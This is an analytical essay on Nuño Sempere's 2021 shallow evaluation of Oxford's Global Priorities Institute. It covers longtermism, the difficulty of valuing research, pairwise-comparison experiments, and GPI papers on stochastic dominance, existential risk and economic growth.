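# Nuño Sempere's 2021 evaluation of the Global Priorities Institute

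## What was GPI, and what was Sempere trying to measure?

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) was a research institute at the University of Oxford, open from 2018 to July 2025, where philosophers, economists and later psychologists studied how to do the most good with limited resources. In June 2021 the forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere published a short evaluation of it, one of twelve in a post called *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*. He wanted to see how useful it would be to evaluate such organisations quantitatively. In GPI's case, he ended up unsure how much the institute's work was worth and how it would have an impact.

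### The institute

GPI formally became part of Oxford in January 2018, and the university announced it that April in *Global Priorities Institute opens at Oxford* (2018). The institute sat within the Faculty of Philosophy and worked closely with the Department of Economics. Its founding director, the philosopher Hilary Greaves, said in *New Global Priorities Institute opens* that the vision was a world that routinely sets its priorities by using evidence and reason to determine what will do the most good. She meant "good" impartially, as far as possible, so that a benefit counts the same whoever receives it and wherever they live.

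Private donors funded GPI's launch. Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, gave over £2 million. The financier Luke Ding committed over £1 million, which secured posts for Greaves and two other philosophers, William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen. The investor Shamil Chandaria committed another £1 million.

GPI organised its work around the question of how someone with fixed resources should use them to do as much good as possible, and it called research on this question global priorities research. For example, a foundation might have to choose between malaria nets, the welfare of farmed animals and the prevention of pandemics. Its staff would need facts about costs and effects, but also a view on how to weigh animals against people, or a small chance of averting a disaster against a sure benefit now. Academics had written a great deal on parts of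 this problem, such as population ethics and the theory of discounting, but usually without a donor's choice in mind. In *Updates from the Global Priorities Institute and how to get involved* (2018), GPI announced its aim to found global priorities research as an academic field, so that policymakers and intergovernmental bodies could base their decisions on it.

GPI's economics research lagged behind its philosophy, and GPI acknowledged that having been founded by philosophers made the economics side harder to build. According to its annual report for 2018–19, every researcher on the team with a doctorate was then a philosopher. The first two full-time postdoctoral economists arrived in autumn 2020, and by the end of the following year GPI had 15 full-time researchers, according to its report on late 2020 to late 2021. So when Sempere evaluated GPI in mid-2021, it was still mostly a philosophy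 group, and those economists had been there less than a year. Psychology became the third discipline, and GPI's own history lists papers in all three.

### Longtermism

From its first year, GPI concentrated on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in choosing what to do now. The case for it starts from the number of people who may live in the future. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical species, it has hundreds of thousands of years ahead of it. In a GPI working paper, Tyler John and MacAskill expected future people to outnumber the living by thousands or millions to one. If those people matter as much as we do, and an action today can change how their lives go or whether they live at all, its effects on them may outweigh all its other effects. The usual example of such an action is reducing the risk of human extinction.

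Strong longtermism is the claim that effects on the very long run matter most. Greaves and MacAskill stated it precisely in a paper that GPI counted among its key work of 2018–19. They claimed that in a wide class of decisions, the best option overall is among the few whose effects on the very long run look best *ex ante*, that is, judged beforehand on what the chooser can know. A chooser can then often ignore the short run. This thesis concerns which options are better, and Mogensen argued against the step by which Greaves and MacAskill moved from it to a claim about what people are obliged to do. Another GPI paper, by Christian Tarsney, took up the objection that we can hardly predict effects so far away, in which case short-term considerations might still decide most choices.

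GPI explained in *Introducing GPI's new research agenda* (2019) that it focused on longtermism because the ideas seemed plausible, they would overturn much ordinary thinking if correct, and few academics were working on them. But global priorities research is broader than longtermism. Half of the same agenda dealt with problems that arise for anyone comparing causes, whether or not they accept longtermism.

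### How a philosophy paper might do good

In *Research Prioritisation at the Global Priorities Institute*, a guide for early-career researchers who wanted to visit, GPI said it deliberately worked with several hypotheses about how publishing an excellent paper could lead to a better world.

One distinction was between a paper's direct impact and its impact through academia. A paper has direct impact when it reaches people who make practical decisions, whether or not other academics take it up. For example, a foundation might change the timing of its grants because of a paper on patience in giving that no journal ever published. A paper can also work through academia by inspiring other scholars to study an important question, and their results may later reach decision-makers. Prestige is critical to the academic route but in itself irrelevant to the direct one.

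GPI also distinguished prioritisation research, which helps people who already want to do as much good as they can work out how, from advocacy research, which tries to persuade more people to want this. It put prioritisation first. It thought prioritisation research also helped with advocacy, since a rigorous body of thought makes the whole enterprise look more sensible to outsiders, but it did not think advocacy research helped with prioritisation in the same way. GPI also told applicants that academic excellence was not enough, and that a fine paper would not normally rank high if it merely added to an existing literature.

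This makes GPI hard to evaluate. Citations and journal placements are some evidence of impact through the academic route, but very little evidence of impact through the direct one. Grants that change direction because of a paper would be good evidence of direct impact, but outsiders seldom know why a funder changed its mind. GPI also had very long-term goals, and reported a reasonably clear idea of what it wanted to have helped bring about in about fifty years. Even for its nearer goals, it had no agreed quantitative measure of progress that Sempere could have used, and relied on what it called "crude indicators", such as the number of papers published. In 2021 it began a project to design better indicators, but suspended the work when its research manager resigned.

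### The post of June 2021

Sempere worked at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit. The EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* describes it as studying forecasting and epistemics, roughly the study of how people come to hold accurate beliefs. ("EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others.) QURI's founder recalls in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that it started in 2019 and built software for estimates and predictions, and that Sempere was on the full-time research staff for a few years.

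The post appeared on 24 June 2021. Its main part evaluates nine organisations. Six worked on policy or on particular dangers: the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Future of Life Institute, the Simon Institute for Long-Term Governance, and a British parliamentary group for future generations. The others were the research group Rethink Priorities, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and the discussion site LessWrong. Sempere put GPI in an appendix, along with the Center on Long-Term Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and labelled these as the evaluations he felt less sure about.

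To keep the job manageable, Sempere mostly skipped organisations already covered in a yearly review of AI alignment charities by a writer known as Larks, as well as "meta-organizations", including funders such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy. The second omission left out a major supporter of GPI, whose grants GPI's ideas might plausibly have influenced. A more curious omission was the Center for Election Science, which promotes better voting systems. Sempere said this was partly for lack of time and partly because its pathway to impact was too solid, while most of the rest had "an impenetrable fog" in theirs.

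Each entry opens with Sempere's level of confidence, followed by the questions someone would have to answer to estimate the organisation's impact, and tentative answers to them. Sempere also made 27 numerical predictions for the project and entered them into Foretold, QURI's forecasting software. These explicit predictions were meant to make the reasoning more reliable.

### Why there was no ranking

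GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for its work on global health, estimates how much good a charity does per dollar so that donors can compare charities. Sempere first expected to produce something similar for longtermist organisations, "just many, many orders of magnitude more uncertain", but did not get that far. He still had to put numbers on the open questions about each organisation and convert every organisation's impact into a common unit.

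An example in the post's notes shows that uncertainty alone would not have ruled out a ranking. Organisation A produces between 1 and 1,000,000 "utilons" (units of value) per unit of resources, and organisation B produces between 0.01 and 1,000. The ranges overlap, so B might be better, but Sempere would still pick A. If every factor of ten within each range is equally likely, B beats A only about 15% of the time, and A's average output is more than 800 times B's.

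But that calculation needs both ranges in utilons. Suppose A's range instead counts philosophy papers and B's counts policy briefings. The result stays the same if one briefing is worth one paper, but if one briefing is worth a thousand papers, B's range becomes 10 to 1,000,000 papers and B is ahead. Someone who doesn't know the exchange rate to within a factor of a thousand cannot rank the two, however carefully they have measured what each produces.

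Sempere had already tried to build such a unit. *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (Sempere, 2021), published that March, used a scale of "Quality Adjusted Research Papers". A particularly valuable paper scored about 1, a fairly valuable one about 0.1, and a good blog post about 0.001. Foundational work, such as Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, scored above 1,000. A research agenda, such as GPI's own, scored 10 to 100. Taken at face value, that is high praise, but Sempere called the scale ad hoc and its spacing a work in progress.

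The scale also did not allow comparisons between fields. Sempere wrote that a fairly valuable paper on AI alignment might turn out to be worth 20 times a fairly valuable paper on food security, and that the true ratio depends partly on moral views, such as how much weight to give to animals or to people who do not yet exist. The prize review therefore judged each project only within its field. This was harder to do in the June post, which covered philosophers, lobbyists and a website. In its notes, Sempere suggested "Quality-Adjusted Research Projects" as a unit, but pointed out that equally good research in different areas leads to different outcomes. Other options in the notes were a "microtopia", one millionth of the value of an ideal longtermist future, and a comparison with the last dollar that Open Philanthropy would spend on longtermist work. Sempere adopted none of them. GPI itself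 existed to study a very similar question, how to compare benefits of different kinds.

Longtermism itself adds to the difficulty, because one of its core propositions, as Sempere put it, is that people may achieve more by working where impact is harder to measure. A later forum discussion, *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, raised the same problem. One participant argued that longtermist work has no concrete feedback loops, so evaluators can do little better than judge people's track records and reasoning. Another, who worked on detecting pandemics early, called this much too strong, because a team can test whether it can find a known virus in sequencing data. The first replied that it takes several guesses to get from such tests to any reduction in catastrophic risk. I think such tests can guide a project but are too far removed from that outcome to rank charities.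 Nobody can test an argument in population ethics by experiment, so GPI had less of this kind of feedback.

### How much work went into it, and what it was for

In the comments, Sempere guessed that the project took him two weeks to a month, not full-time. He hadn't recorded how long he spent on each organisation, but even a full working month split equally among the twelve organisations would be less than two days each.

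Sempere also acknowledged past mistakes. By Sempere's count, an earlier review of 24 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund contained 2 significant mistakes and about half a dozen minor ones, and the March review had significant errors in at least 3 of its 10 evaluations. These rates of significant error, 8% and at least 30%, include only the errors that were found, and many errors of judgement never would be. Forecasters normally improve by comparing their predictions with what happened, but no event reveals the value of a research paper, and Sempere noted that one can check estimates in this domain only against other people's intuitions. In the June post, Sempere warned against using its evaluations, as they stood, for real decisions.

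That warning fits Sempere's aims for the evaluation. Michael Aird, who worked for two of the organisations in the post, listed possible purposes in the comments and asked which applied. Sempere gave an unqualified yes to testing whether this sort of evaluation could be done and sharing the lessons. Sempere also wanted to learn about the longtermist world, show what an organisation like QURI could do, and improve the infrastructure for making predictions in bulk. Sempere had not aimed to guide small donors, and holding the organisations to account was "not really" an aim either.

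Sempere had a more specific aim for large donors, which was to show them what kind of research they could buy before giving. A better version of the post would cost $5,000 to $10,000, so it would pay for itself if it improved a $50,000 donation by more than 10 to 20%. Sempere thought it "plausibly" would.

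## What did the entry say about GPI, and is its reasoning sound?

Sempere began the entry by warning that he was unsure how valuable GPI's work was and unsure of his ability to judge it. These doubts fit GPI's place in the appendix, among the evaluations he trusted least.

### The five questions

Sempere listed five questions that someone would have to answer to estimate GPI's impact:

- How promising is its long-term strategy of influencing reputable academics?
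- Is it discovering new and important truths?
- Does its research answer the question it set itself, of how to do the most good with given resources?
- Is its advocacy paying off?
- Will it be able to get promising economists?

The question about economists is the easiest to check, because anyone can count them later. The question about truths is the hardest, because philosophers disagree about which of their results are true, let alone which are important. The question about advocacy fits GPI less well than the others, because GPI put prioritisation research first.

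In the next part of the entry, headed "Tentative answers", Sempere mostly discussed how philosophy of this kind could do any good at all, rather than going through the questions. He never said whether GPI's research answered its founding question, and on economists he noted only that GPI was hiring them.

### The six pathways

Sempere gave six pathways to impact, and their numbers matter for the verdict.

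1. **Better allocation of donations.** A very large donor may need philosophical clarity to spend well. Sempere's examples were Open Philanthropy and the Gates Foundation, where a subtle change of philosophical view could move a lot of money. If a foundation gives away $500 million a year and an argument shifts 2% of that, the argument has moved $10 million. He added that some empirical questions could matter as much, such as whether we live at the "hinge of history", an unusually influential time. A donor who thinks so has a reason to spend now rather than save.
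2. **Academic consensus leading to policy.** If academics come to accept longtermism, they give later policy work a philosophical backbone. Sempere named no particular policy.
3. **Prestige leading to policy.** Academics may gain influence from their standing even if their field is useless. Sempere imagined an Oxford professor testifying to the UK Parliament about future generations. Members might listen because of the professorship, whatever its subject.
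4. **New ideas leading to new organisations.** Philosophers might discover that invertebrates have some moral weight, or that most of humanity's value lies in the far future, and others could then found organisations to act on it. Sempere's "particularly striking" example was the work of the economist Philip Trammell on patient philanthropy, the idea of investing money now in order to give more later. It might lead to a fund for that purpose. He also mentioned Brian Tomasik's essays on reducing suffering, which were not GPI's work.
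5. **Movement building.** Good philosophy might help a movement grow, particularly inside universities. Professors might teach courses on longtermism, for instance.
6. **Safer AI.** Extreme clarity about ethics and decision theory (the theory of rational choice) would help people to build safer AI. Sempere gave no example and said this didn't seem to be GPI's focus.

The first of these pathways depends on GPI being right, because a donor who reallocates money based on a mistaken argument may do harm. The prestige pathway can bring influence even if GPI is wrong, since on Sempere's own account the professor's testimony carries weight regardless of what the professor studies. That testimony could promote a bad idea in Parliament as easily as a good one. So the question about important truths is crucial for some of the pathways. It is almost irrelevant to whether prestige brings influence, but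 it still matters for whether that influence does any good.

Sempere presents nearly everything in the list as a possibility. The only GPI work he named there was Trammell's, and its practical result was still to come.

### The verdict

Sempere gave his verdict partly in numbers. He thought GPI was mostly aiming for 2 and hiring economists "to allow for 3". He thought 5 was happening too, but could not tell what part GPI played in it, though that part might be substantial.

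The numbers refer to the six-item list as it stands on the Effective Altruism Forum, where item 5 is movement building. On that reading, the verdict makes sense. GPI was trying to build an academic consensus that could later change policy, and was adding economists for prestige, while longtermism spread in universities with an unknown amount of help from GPI. Item 3 opens with "In particular", so it is easy to mistake for a special case of item 2. Combining the two would make safer AI the fifth item, and Sempere would then be reporting progress on the one pathway he had just set aside.

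Sempere was "personally confused" about the value of GPI's papers, though some people he respected had told him that some were great. He closed by saying that prestige might enable policy work later, and that economics research, which GPI was expanding into, "seems more valuable".

Sempere left the first and fourth pathways out of his verdict. This is odd, because the fourth contains his best example and research can reach decision-makers through either one without first persuading an academic discipline. GPI itself included this kind of direct impact among its hypotheses.

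### Weak points

The entry gives no argument for preferring economics, but there are at least three possible ones. First, governments employ many economists and few philosophers, so economists may be heard more easily. Second, GPI had very few economists in 2021, so hiring another might have added more than hiring another philosopher. Third, economists might work on questions whose answers change more decisions, which Trammell's example would support. The second advantage would shrink as GPI hired more economists, while the other two could hold however many it had.

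The preference is also hard to reconcile with the prestige pathway. If an Oxford title carries prestige in any field, GPI already had Oxford philosophers and gained little from adding economists. Hiring economists for prestige makes sense only if policymakers give economics more weight than philosophy, which Sempere may well have believed but did not say. Even then, the value would come from the economists' standing, whereas his closing remark was about their research.

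Sempere gave no budget or headcount for GPI, though he did for other organisations in the post. He put the British parliamentary group at roughly $40,000 for one full-time employee in 2020, 80,000 Hours at about $3 million and 19 staff, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, another organisation in the appendix, at an expected $1.83 million and 13.7 staff for 2021. The last two work out at about $158,000 and $134,000 per person. Without a cost for GPI, a donor could not have judged whether it was a good buy, even with a confident view of its impact.

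Sempere pointed out that GPI's list of publications included papers by people who weren't affiliated with it, so crediting the whole list to GPI would overstate its output.

The GPI entry doesn't contain any forecasts either. Sempere's own archived copy of the post keeps a link to Foretold wherever he embedded predictions, and these links appear under nine organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute in the same appendix, but not under GPI. For Rethink Priorities, he asked how many full-time staff would be producing high-quality longtermist research by 2025. He could have made forecasts on a similar question about GPI's economists, or on the launch of a patient philanthropy fund, which later readers could have scored.

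Sempere also relied on other people's opinions. All three sources he listed came from GPI: its research agenda, its 2020 annual report and its list of papers. The only outside evidence on quality was the view of people he respected, and he didn't say who they were, how many there were or which papers they meant. "Some are great" is also compatible with almost any view of the institute. If a handful of papers produce most of the value in research, a few great ones might justify GPI's whole cost even if the rest were worthless.

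Sempere was more careful about this with other organisations. When colleagues doubted the quality of work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), he called for independent experts to assess it. He suggested the same for the Future of Humanity Institute's biosecurity group, but not for GPI.

None of the post's comments discusses GPI, so readers did not fill these gaps, though they did improve other parts of the evaluation. David Denkenberger of ALLFED explained how his organisation's cost-effectiveness model defined one of its terms, and Sempere found he had misread it. He raised the top of his range for how far preparation could soften a catastrophe from 5% to 15%. That exchange was possible because Sempere had written down a number that someone could correct, and the GPI entry contains no such number.

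### What the entry gets right

Sempere was open about the limits of what he knew. He did not calculate a score for GPI by multiplying six guessed probabilities by six guessed benefits, which would have looked more rigorous without adding information. He also warned that he might have missed some pathways.

The list is useful because it shows an evaluator where to look. Someone testing the first pathway would ask grantmakers what changed their minds, and someone testing movement building would look for university courses and ask who started them. Sorting the problem this way is a reasonable result for an evaluation that probably took a day or two. But the entry is very weak evidence of how much GPI was worth, and Sempere said roughly as much.

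### Can respected people value research?

Nine months later, Sempere ran an experiment directly relevant to the opinions he had relied on. He asked six researchers he held in high regard to value 15 works (Sempere 2022, *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*). The researchers were Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and QURI's founder, Ozzie Gooen. The works ranged from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum to Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, and included GPI's research agenda and Sempere's own post of June 2021.

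Sempere had hoped to turn the group's answers into a common unit of research value, which his evaluation had lacked. Forecasters could then predict how highly the group would rate a new project, and donors could use those predictions to decide what to fund.

The researchers used a small web application, described in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (2021). Users see two items and enter how many times more valuable the first is than the second. The application sorts the items as they go, so nobody can put A above B, B above C and C above A. This guarantees a consistent order, but the ratios users enter can still contradict each other.

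Sempere gave one reference paper a value of 1 and valued the other works relative to it. When several chains of comparisons linked a work to the reference, he took the geometric mean of the resulting values. In his example, one chain links work B to the reference through two other works, and its ratios of 3, 2 and 10 multiply to give B a value of 60. A second chain gives 20 and a direct comparison gives 25, so B's combined value is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. In the actual evaluation, the reference was a paper on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it.

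The six broadly agreed on the order of the works but not on how much more valuable one was than another. Moorhouse's values covered 5.1 orders of magnitude, so the best work was worth about 130,000 times the worst. Leech's covered 12.6, a ratio of about 4 trillion. The average range was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

Leech defended the wide range in the comments. He estimated that a short wiki entry on the Center for Election Science had perhaps 100,000 times fewer readers than *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, concerned a problem more than 1,000 times less important, and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplied together, these differences already span 11 orders of magnitude. The argument has some merit, but it multiplies three rough guesses, which compound quickly, and Moorhouse arrived at a far smaller range for the same works.

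The researchers also contradicted themselves. Yagudin's step-by-step answers implied that one work was worth 400 times another, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly. For one pair in Leech's results, one route through the comparisons gave a ratio of 10 and another gave 50,000, even though Leech had been trying to be consistent.

### How the agenda scored

The statistician Jonas Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, reanalysed the same answers. He treated each answer as the true ratio of two values multiplied by some random error. Taking logarithms turns this into an ordinary regression:

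$$\log d_{ij} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \sigma\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is how many times more valuable the researcher called work $i$ than work $j$, $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$ are the logarithms of the two values, and $\sigma$ measures how inconsistent the researcher is. The regression finds the values that best fit all of the researcher's answers at once.

Moss printed Leech's scores but only plotted those of the other five. Leech's score for GPI's agenda is 3 on a natural-log scale, or about 20 times the value of the reference paper. That puts it third of the 15, behind Shannon's paper (8) and *Superintelligence* (7). Sempere's *Shallow evaluations* scores −4, so Leech valued the agenda roughly a thousand times as highly as the post that evaluated GPI. The 20 is also within the range of 10 to 100 that Sempere had given research agendas in March 2021.

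Leech's answers do not clearly show that he valued the agenda above the reference paper, although the agenda's score looks favorable to GPI. The 95% interval for Shannon's paper runs from about 135 to 150,000 times the reference, and Moss found that Leech's intervals were about equally wide for all the works except the reference. An interval that wide around the agenda's score would run from about 0.6 to nearly 700 times the reference.

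His direct answers about the agenda show why. He said that Shannon's paper was worth 1,000 times as much as the agenda, but the fitted scores imply about 150. He said the agenda was worth 100 times as much as Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, but the scores imply about 1,100. Even the total spread depends on the method. Leech's fitted scores cover fewer than 9 orders of magnitude, while Sempere calculated 12.6.

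Moss was nevertheless more positive about the data than Sempere was. He measured the agreement among all six at 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and was impressed. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.40 for Moorhouse and Leech to 0.91 for Leech and Yagudin. Leech's inconsistency score was more than twice anyone else's, but it was similar to the others' when Moss removed four of the answers.

Both readings can be right. The list ranged from a forum comment to the founding paper of information theory, and people who agree about those extremes will show high agreement overall, even if they differ tenfold on the works in between. Someone judging GPI needs to make finer comparisons, such as whether one good philosophy paper is worth more than another, or more than a good paper on pandemics. The experiment gives little reason to trust quick opinions on those comparisons.

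### Zhang's objection, and how to do better

Zhang, one of the six researchers, doubted that anyone could do the task in the hour or two that each of them spent. Zhang had very little intuition about what difference a piece of research had made without thinking about it deeply, because most of the impact comes from a few works and depends on whether particular things happened, such as a certain funder making a better decision because of a report. Zhang conceded that this might just be an excuse for a poor set of rankings. The objection applies fully to GPI's first pathway, because a reader needs information about a large donor to know whether a paper influenced them, and can't work it out from how good the paper is.

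Some participants were also confused about what "value" meant. Sempere said that next time he would specify whether he wanted a work's total value, its counterfactual value, or its Shapley value, which divides the credit among everyone who contributed. These could differ a lot for an early paper in a new field, since someone else might have written something similar a few years later.

Sempere proposed a procedure based on the Delphi method, a way of pooling expert judgement in rounds. Participants would first make estimates alone, then adjust them to be more consistent, then discuss them with each other. Someone would then combine the results. Leech suggested discussing the works on which people differed most and then testing everyone again. He expected most large gaps to come from a fact that only some people knew, or from a difference in values. He also saw a danger that persuasive or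 high-status people might sway the others. Keeping the first set of answers would at least show how far people had moved.

Moss disagreed that people should make their answers consistent. He thought they should answer each comparison separately and let the statistical analysis handle any contradictions, because trying to be consistent makes later answers depend on earlier ones and may introduce bias. That seems right for measuring what people already think. But if they haven't thought much about the question, as Zhang said of himself, measuring their first impressions more precisely won't help, and discussion at least gives them a chance to learn something.

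Better estimates of the agenda's value would still not amount to an evaluation of GPI. The October 2020 version of *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, by Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, names nine research contributors and is a plan for future work. Greaves and colleagues stressed that it listed fairly broad themes, not specific research questions. Most of its value therefore depends on what people went on to write because of it, and adding the agenda's value to the value of those papers would count some of the same benefit twice.

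## Did GPI's research find out important things, and did it attract economists?

GPI's philosophers worked out much of what strong longtermism depends on, though they did not settle whether it is true. GPI also hired economists, but none of its staff published in the top five economics journals, and people employed elsewhere wrote most of the journal articles on its economics list.

### The case for strong longtermism

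By 2021 Greaves and MacAskill had narrowed their thesis from a wide class of decisions to the most important ones people face today, such as how a society spends its money or how someone chooses a career. *The case for strong longtermism* (2021) claimed that in these decisions any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They used "the far future" to mean everything from about 100 years on.

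Greaves and MacAskill defended this by comparing costs. Malaria bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, and they took that rate as roughly the most good that money can do in the near future. They left out any long-run effects of the bednets themselves.

The effects of most actions fade or are unpredictable, so Greaves and MacAskill looked for "persistent states", conditions that tend to last once the world enters them. Extinction is the clearest example, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. A small change in the chance of extinction therefore changes the prospects of everyone who might live afterwards.

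They valued such a change by multiplying the reduction in risk that $100 buys by the expected number of future beings. Their main estimate was 10²⁴, because humanity might settle space or create conscious digital beings. Even a 0.01% chance of filling the Milky Way would add 10³² to the expected total. For readers who find this far-fetched, they repeated the calculation with 10¹⁸ and with 10¹⁴, the estimate if humanity stays on Earth for about a million years.

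| What $100 pays for | Lives gained if 10²⁴ are expected | If 10¹⁸ | If 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Making advanced AI safer | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

With the smallest estimate, only the work on AI beats bednets, and that row has the least evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion, well spent, would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledged that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. But work on AI would still beat bednets if the AI figure were 1,000 times too high.

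One can also accept the numbers but reject the method. On these assumptions, $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, while spending it on bednets would save about 250,000 people. Philosophers call it "fanatical" to give up a near-certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one. According to Thornley's *Summary*, Greaves and MacAskill thought this was one of the most pressing objections. They replied that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, and that 1 in 100,000 may not be small enough to count as fanatical.

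### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, the paper Sempere singled out in a note to his evaluation, Tarsney (2018) looked for a rule that would usually agree with expected value but would not force anyone to pursue very unlikely payoffs. An option's expected value is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability.

One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each payoff level, and a better chance of reaching at least one. Tarsney's example uses a fair coin and two tickets. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails. Both give a 50% chance of winning at least $1, but only the Tails ticket gives any chance of winning $2. The Tails ticket therefore dominates, even though the Heads ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

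Almost everyone agrees that it is irrational to choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposed that this is the only requirement of rational choice, so any option is permissible unless another dominates it. At first sight, this seems to permit far too much, since someone could choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000 because neither option dominates the other.

Tarsney's solution was to account for the chooser's uncertainty about the rest of the world. Someone who cares about the total value in the world is very unsure what that total is, whatever they choose. Suppose they can do nothing, or take a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or end one. Suppose also that, for any given total, the value of the rest of the world has a 1-in-1,000 chance of falling within each one-life-wide band near it.

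- The gamble lifts the world up to that total if the world was less than two lives short (2 in 1,000) and the gamble succeeds (1 in 2). The chance of both is 1 in 1,000.
- It drags the world below that total if the world was less than one life above it (1 in 1,000) and the gamble fails (1 in 2). The chance of both is 1 in 2,000.

So the gamble makes the world more likely to reach that total. If the probabilities change slowly enough from one band to the next, this is true for every total, and the gamble dominates doing nothing. The rule, which seemed to permit almost any choice, then requires the one with the higher expected value.

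Long shots need far more uncertainty to dominate. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10 billion lives has ten times the expected value of saving one life for certain, but it can never raise the chance of reaching a given total by more than one in a billion. In the example above, saving one life for certain raises that chance by 1 in 1,000. The long shot can't dominate until the chooser is so uncertain that every one-life band has a probability below one in a billion.

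How much this restrains fanaticism depends on how uncertain people should be about the value in the universe. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* says we are probably extremely uncertain, and so concludes in favour of speculative gambles. Sempere read the paper similarly in 2021, saying it might persuade people who distrust expected value to accept some long shots, if the probabilities were not too small. He was very sceptical that dominance could be a complete decision theory.

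In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) called that larger claim "absurd" and wondered whether academic incentives had encouraged it. His objection is partly mistaken, because he took Tarsney to be saying that when neither option dominates, the rationality of each is undefined. Under Tarsney's rule, both are permissible in that case. Sempere still wanted to keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail.

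The argument seems to have been published as *Expected Value, to a Point*, which Tarsney lists among his articles in the philosophy journal *Noûs*. It appeared in 2025, seven years after the working paper, and its title no longer mentions a general decision theory. The mathematical result is among the clearest examples of GPI discovering something new, because it holds even if one rejects Tarsney's larger proposal.

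### How much is it worth to reduce existential risk?

David Thorstad, a philosopher on GPI's staff, argued that longtermists had overestimated the value of reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). He made the case in two leading journals, with *High Risk, Low Reward* in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* (2023) and *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* in *Ethics* (2024).

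A simple model shows the difficulty. If humanity faces the same risk $r$ of extinction every century, then after surviving this century it can expect to survive

$$\frac{1-r}{r}$$

more centuries. At a risk of 20%, that is only four. With 10 billion lives per century, the expected future contains 40 billion people, far fewer than even the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. A high risk makes it more urgent to prevent a catastrophe now, but it also means that another one will probably destroy most of what was saved.

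With 40 billion future people, $100 spent on AI safety in their table gains 0.04 lives, compared with a trillion in the main estimate. That is still slightly better than bednets, but pandemic preparedness now gains thousands of times fewer lives than bednets for the same money. Expecting even 10¹⁴ future lives at this population requires believing that the risk will average about 1 in 10,000 per century.

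A longtermist can reply that the danger will pass. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every century, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving all of it. The dispute then depends on whether risk will fall that far. In their *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024), GPI's philosophers treated this as an open question, cited Thorstad's work on it, and wrote that they did not collectively advocate any view.

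Their publications support this. Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023) reached mixed conclusions about how far the difficulty of prediction weakens the case for longtermism. Thorstad argued in *The Scope of Longtermism* that in most decisions the expected long-term benefits do not outweigh everything else. Carl Shulman and GPI's Elliott Thornley argued in a working paper for the institute that a leading longtermist argument is unsuitable for a democracy because it would require reducing existential risk even if that meant extreme sacrifices for people alive today.

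Greaves co-wrote the best-known argument for longtermism, but she later conceded that the usual case establishes little. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, her paper with Tarsney, distinguishes the minimal version that standard arguments support from a more expansive one, and reaches no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) is a free 608-page volume from Oxford University Press, with chapters by supporters and critics of longtermism. The contributors discussed whether anyone can predict and control the far future, which priorities longtermism recommends, and what it would mean for political and legal institutions. Some contributors came from outside philosophy. The economics student Shakked Noy and the economist Ilan Noy wrote a chapter called *The Short-Termism of "Hard" Economics*, which Shakked Noy introduced in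 a *Summary thread* (2025).

It is hard to say whether GPI discovered important truths about longtermism itself, since its own philosophers disagreed about it. But its research did clarify which assumptions matter, showing that the strength of the case for longtermism varies by many orders of magnitude with the risk one expects in later centuries. People can now use that to judge longtermism, rather than relying on a general feeling about future people.

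### Could economic growth reduce the risk?

Economics can help with the question Thorstad raised. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a GPI working paper, Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner studied how economic growth affects existential risk. The central idea, according to GPI's *Economics Research Agenda* (2024), is that growth makes people value extra consumption less and their lives more.

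As people become richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, and they lose more by dying because their lives are better. They will therefore give up a larger share of their consumption for safety. For example, suppose a year's welfare is measured by the logarithm of consumption, with zero set at the level of consumption where life is barely worth living. Someone consuming 20 times that level would give up about 3% of a year's consumption to remove a 1% risk of losing the year. Someone consuming 400 times that level would give up about 6%.

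Third, if spending on safety grows fast enough to outpace the dangers of new technology, the risk per year eventually falls. It may rise first, because a society can invent dangerous things before it is rich enough to spend much on protection. This complicates the case for slowing growth, because faster growth may increase the risk in a given year but shortens the time a society spends at the most dangerous stage.

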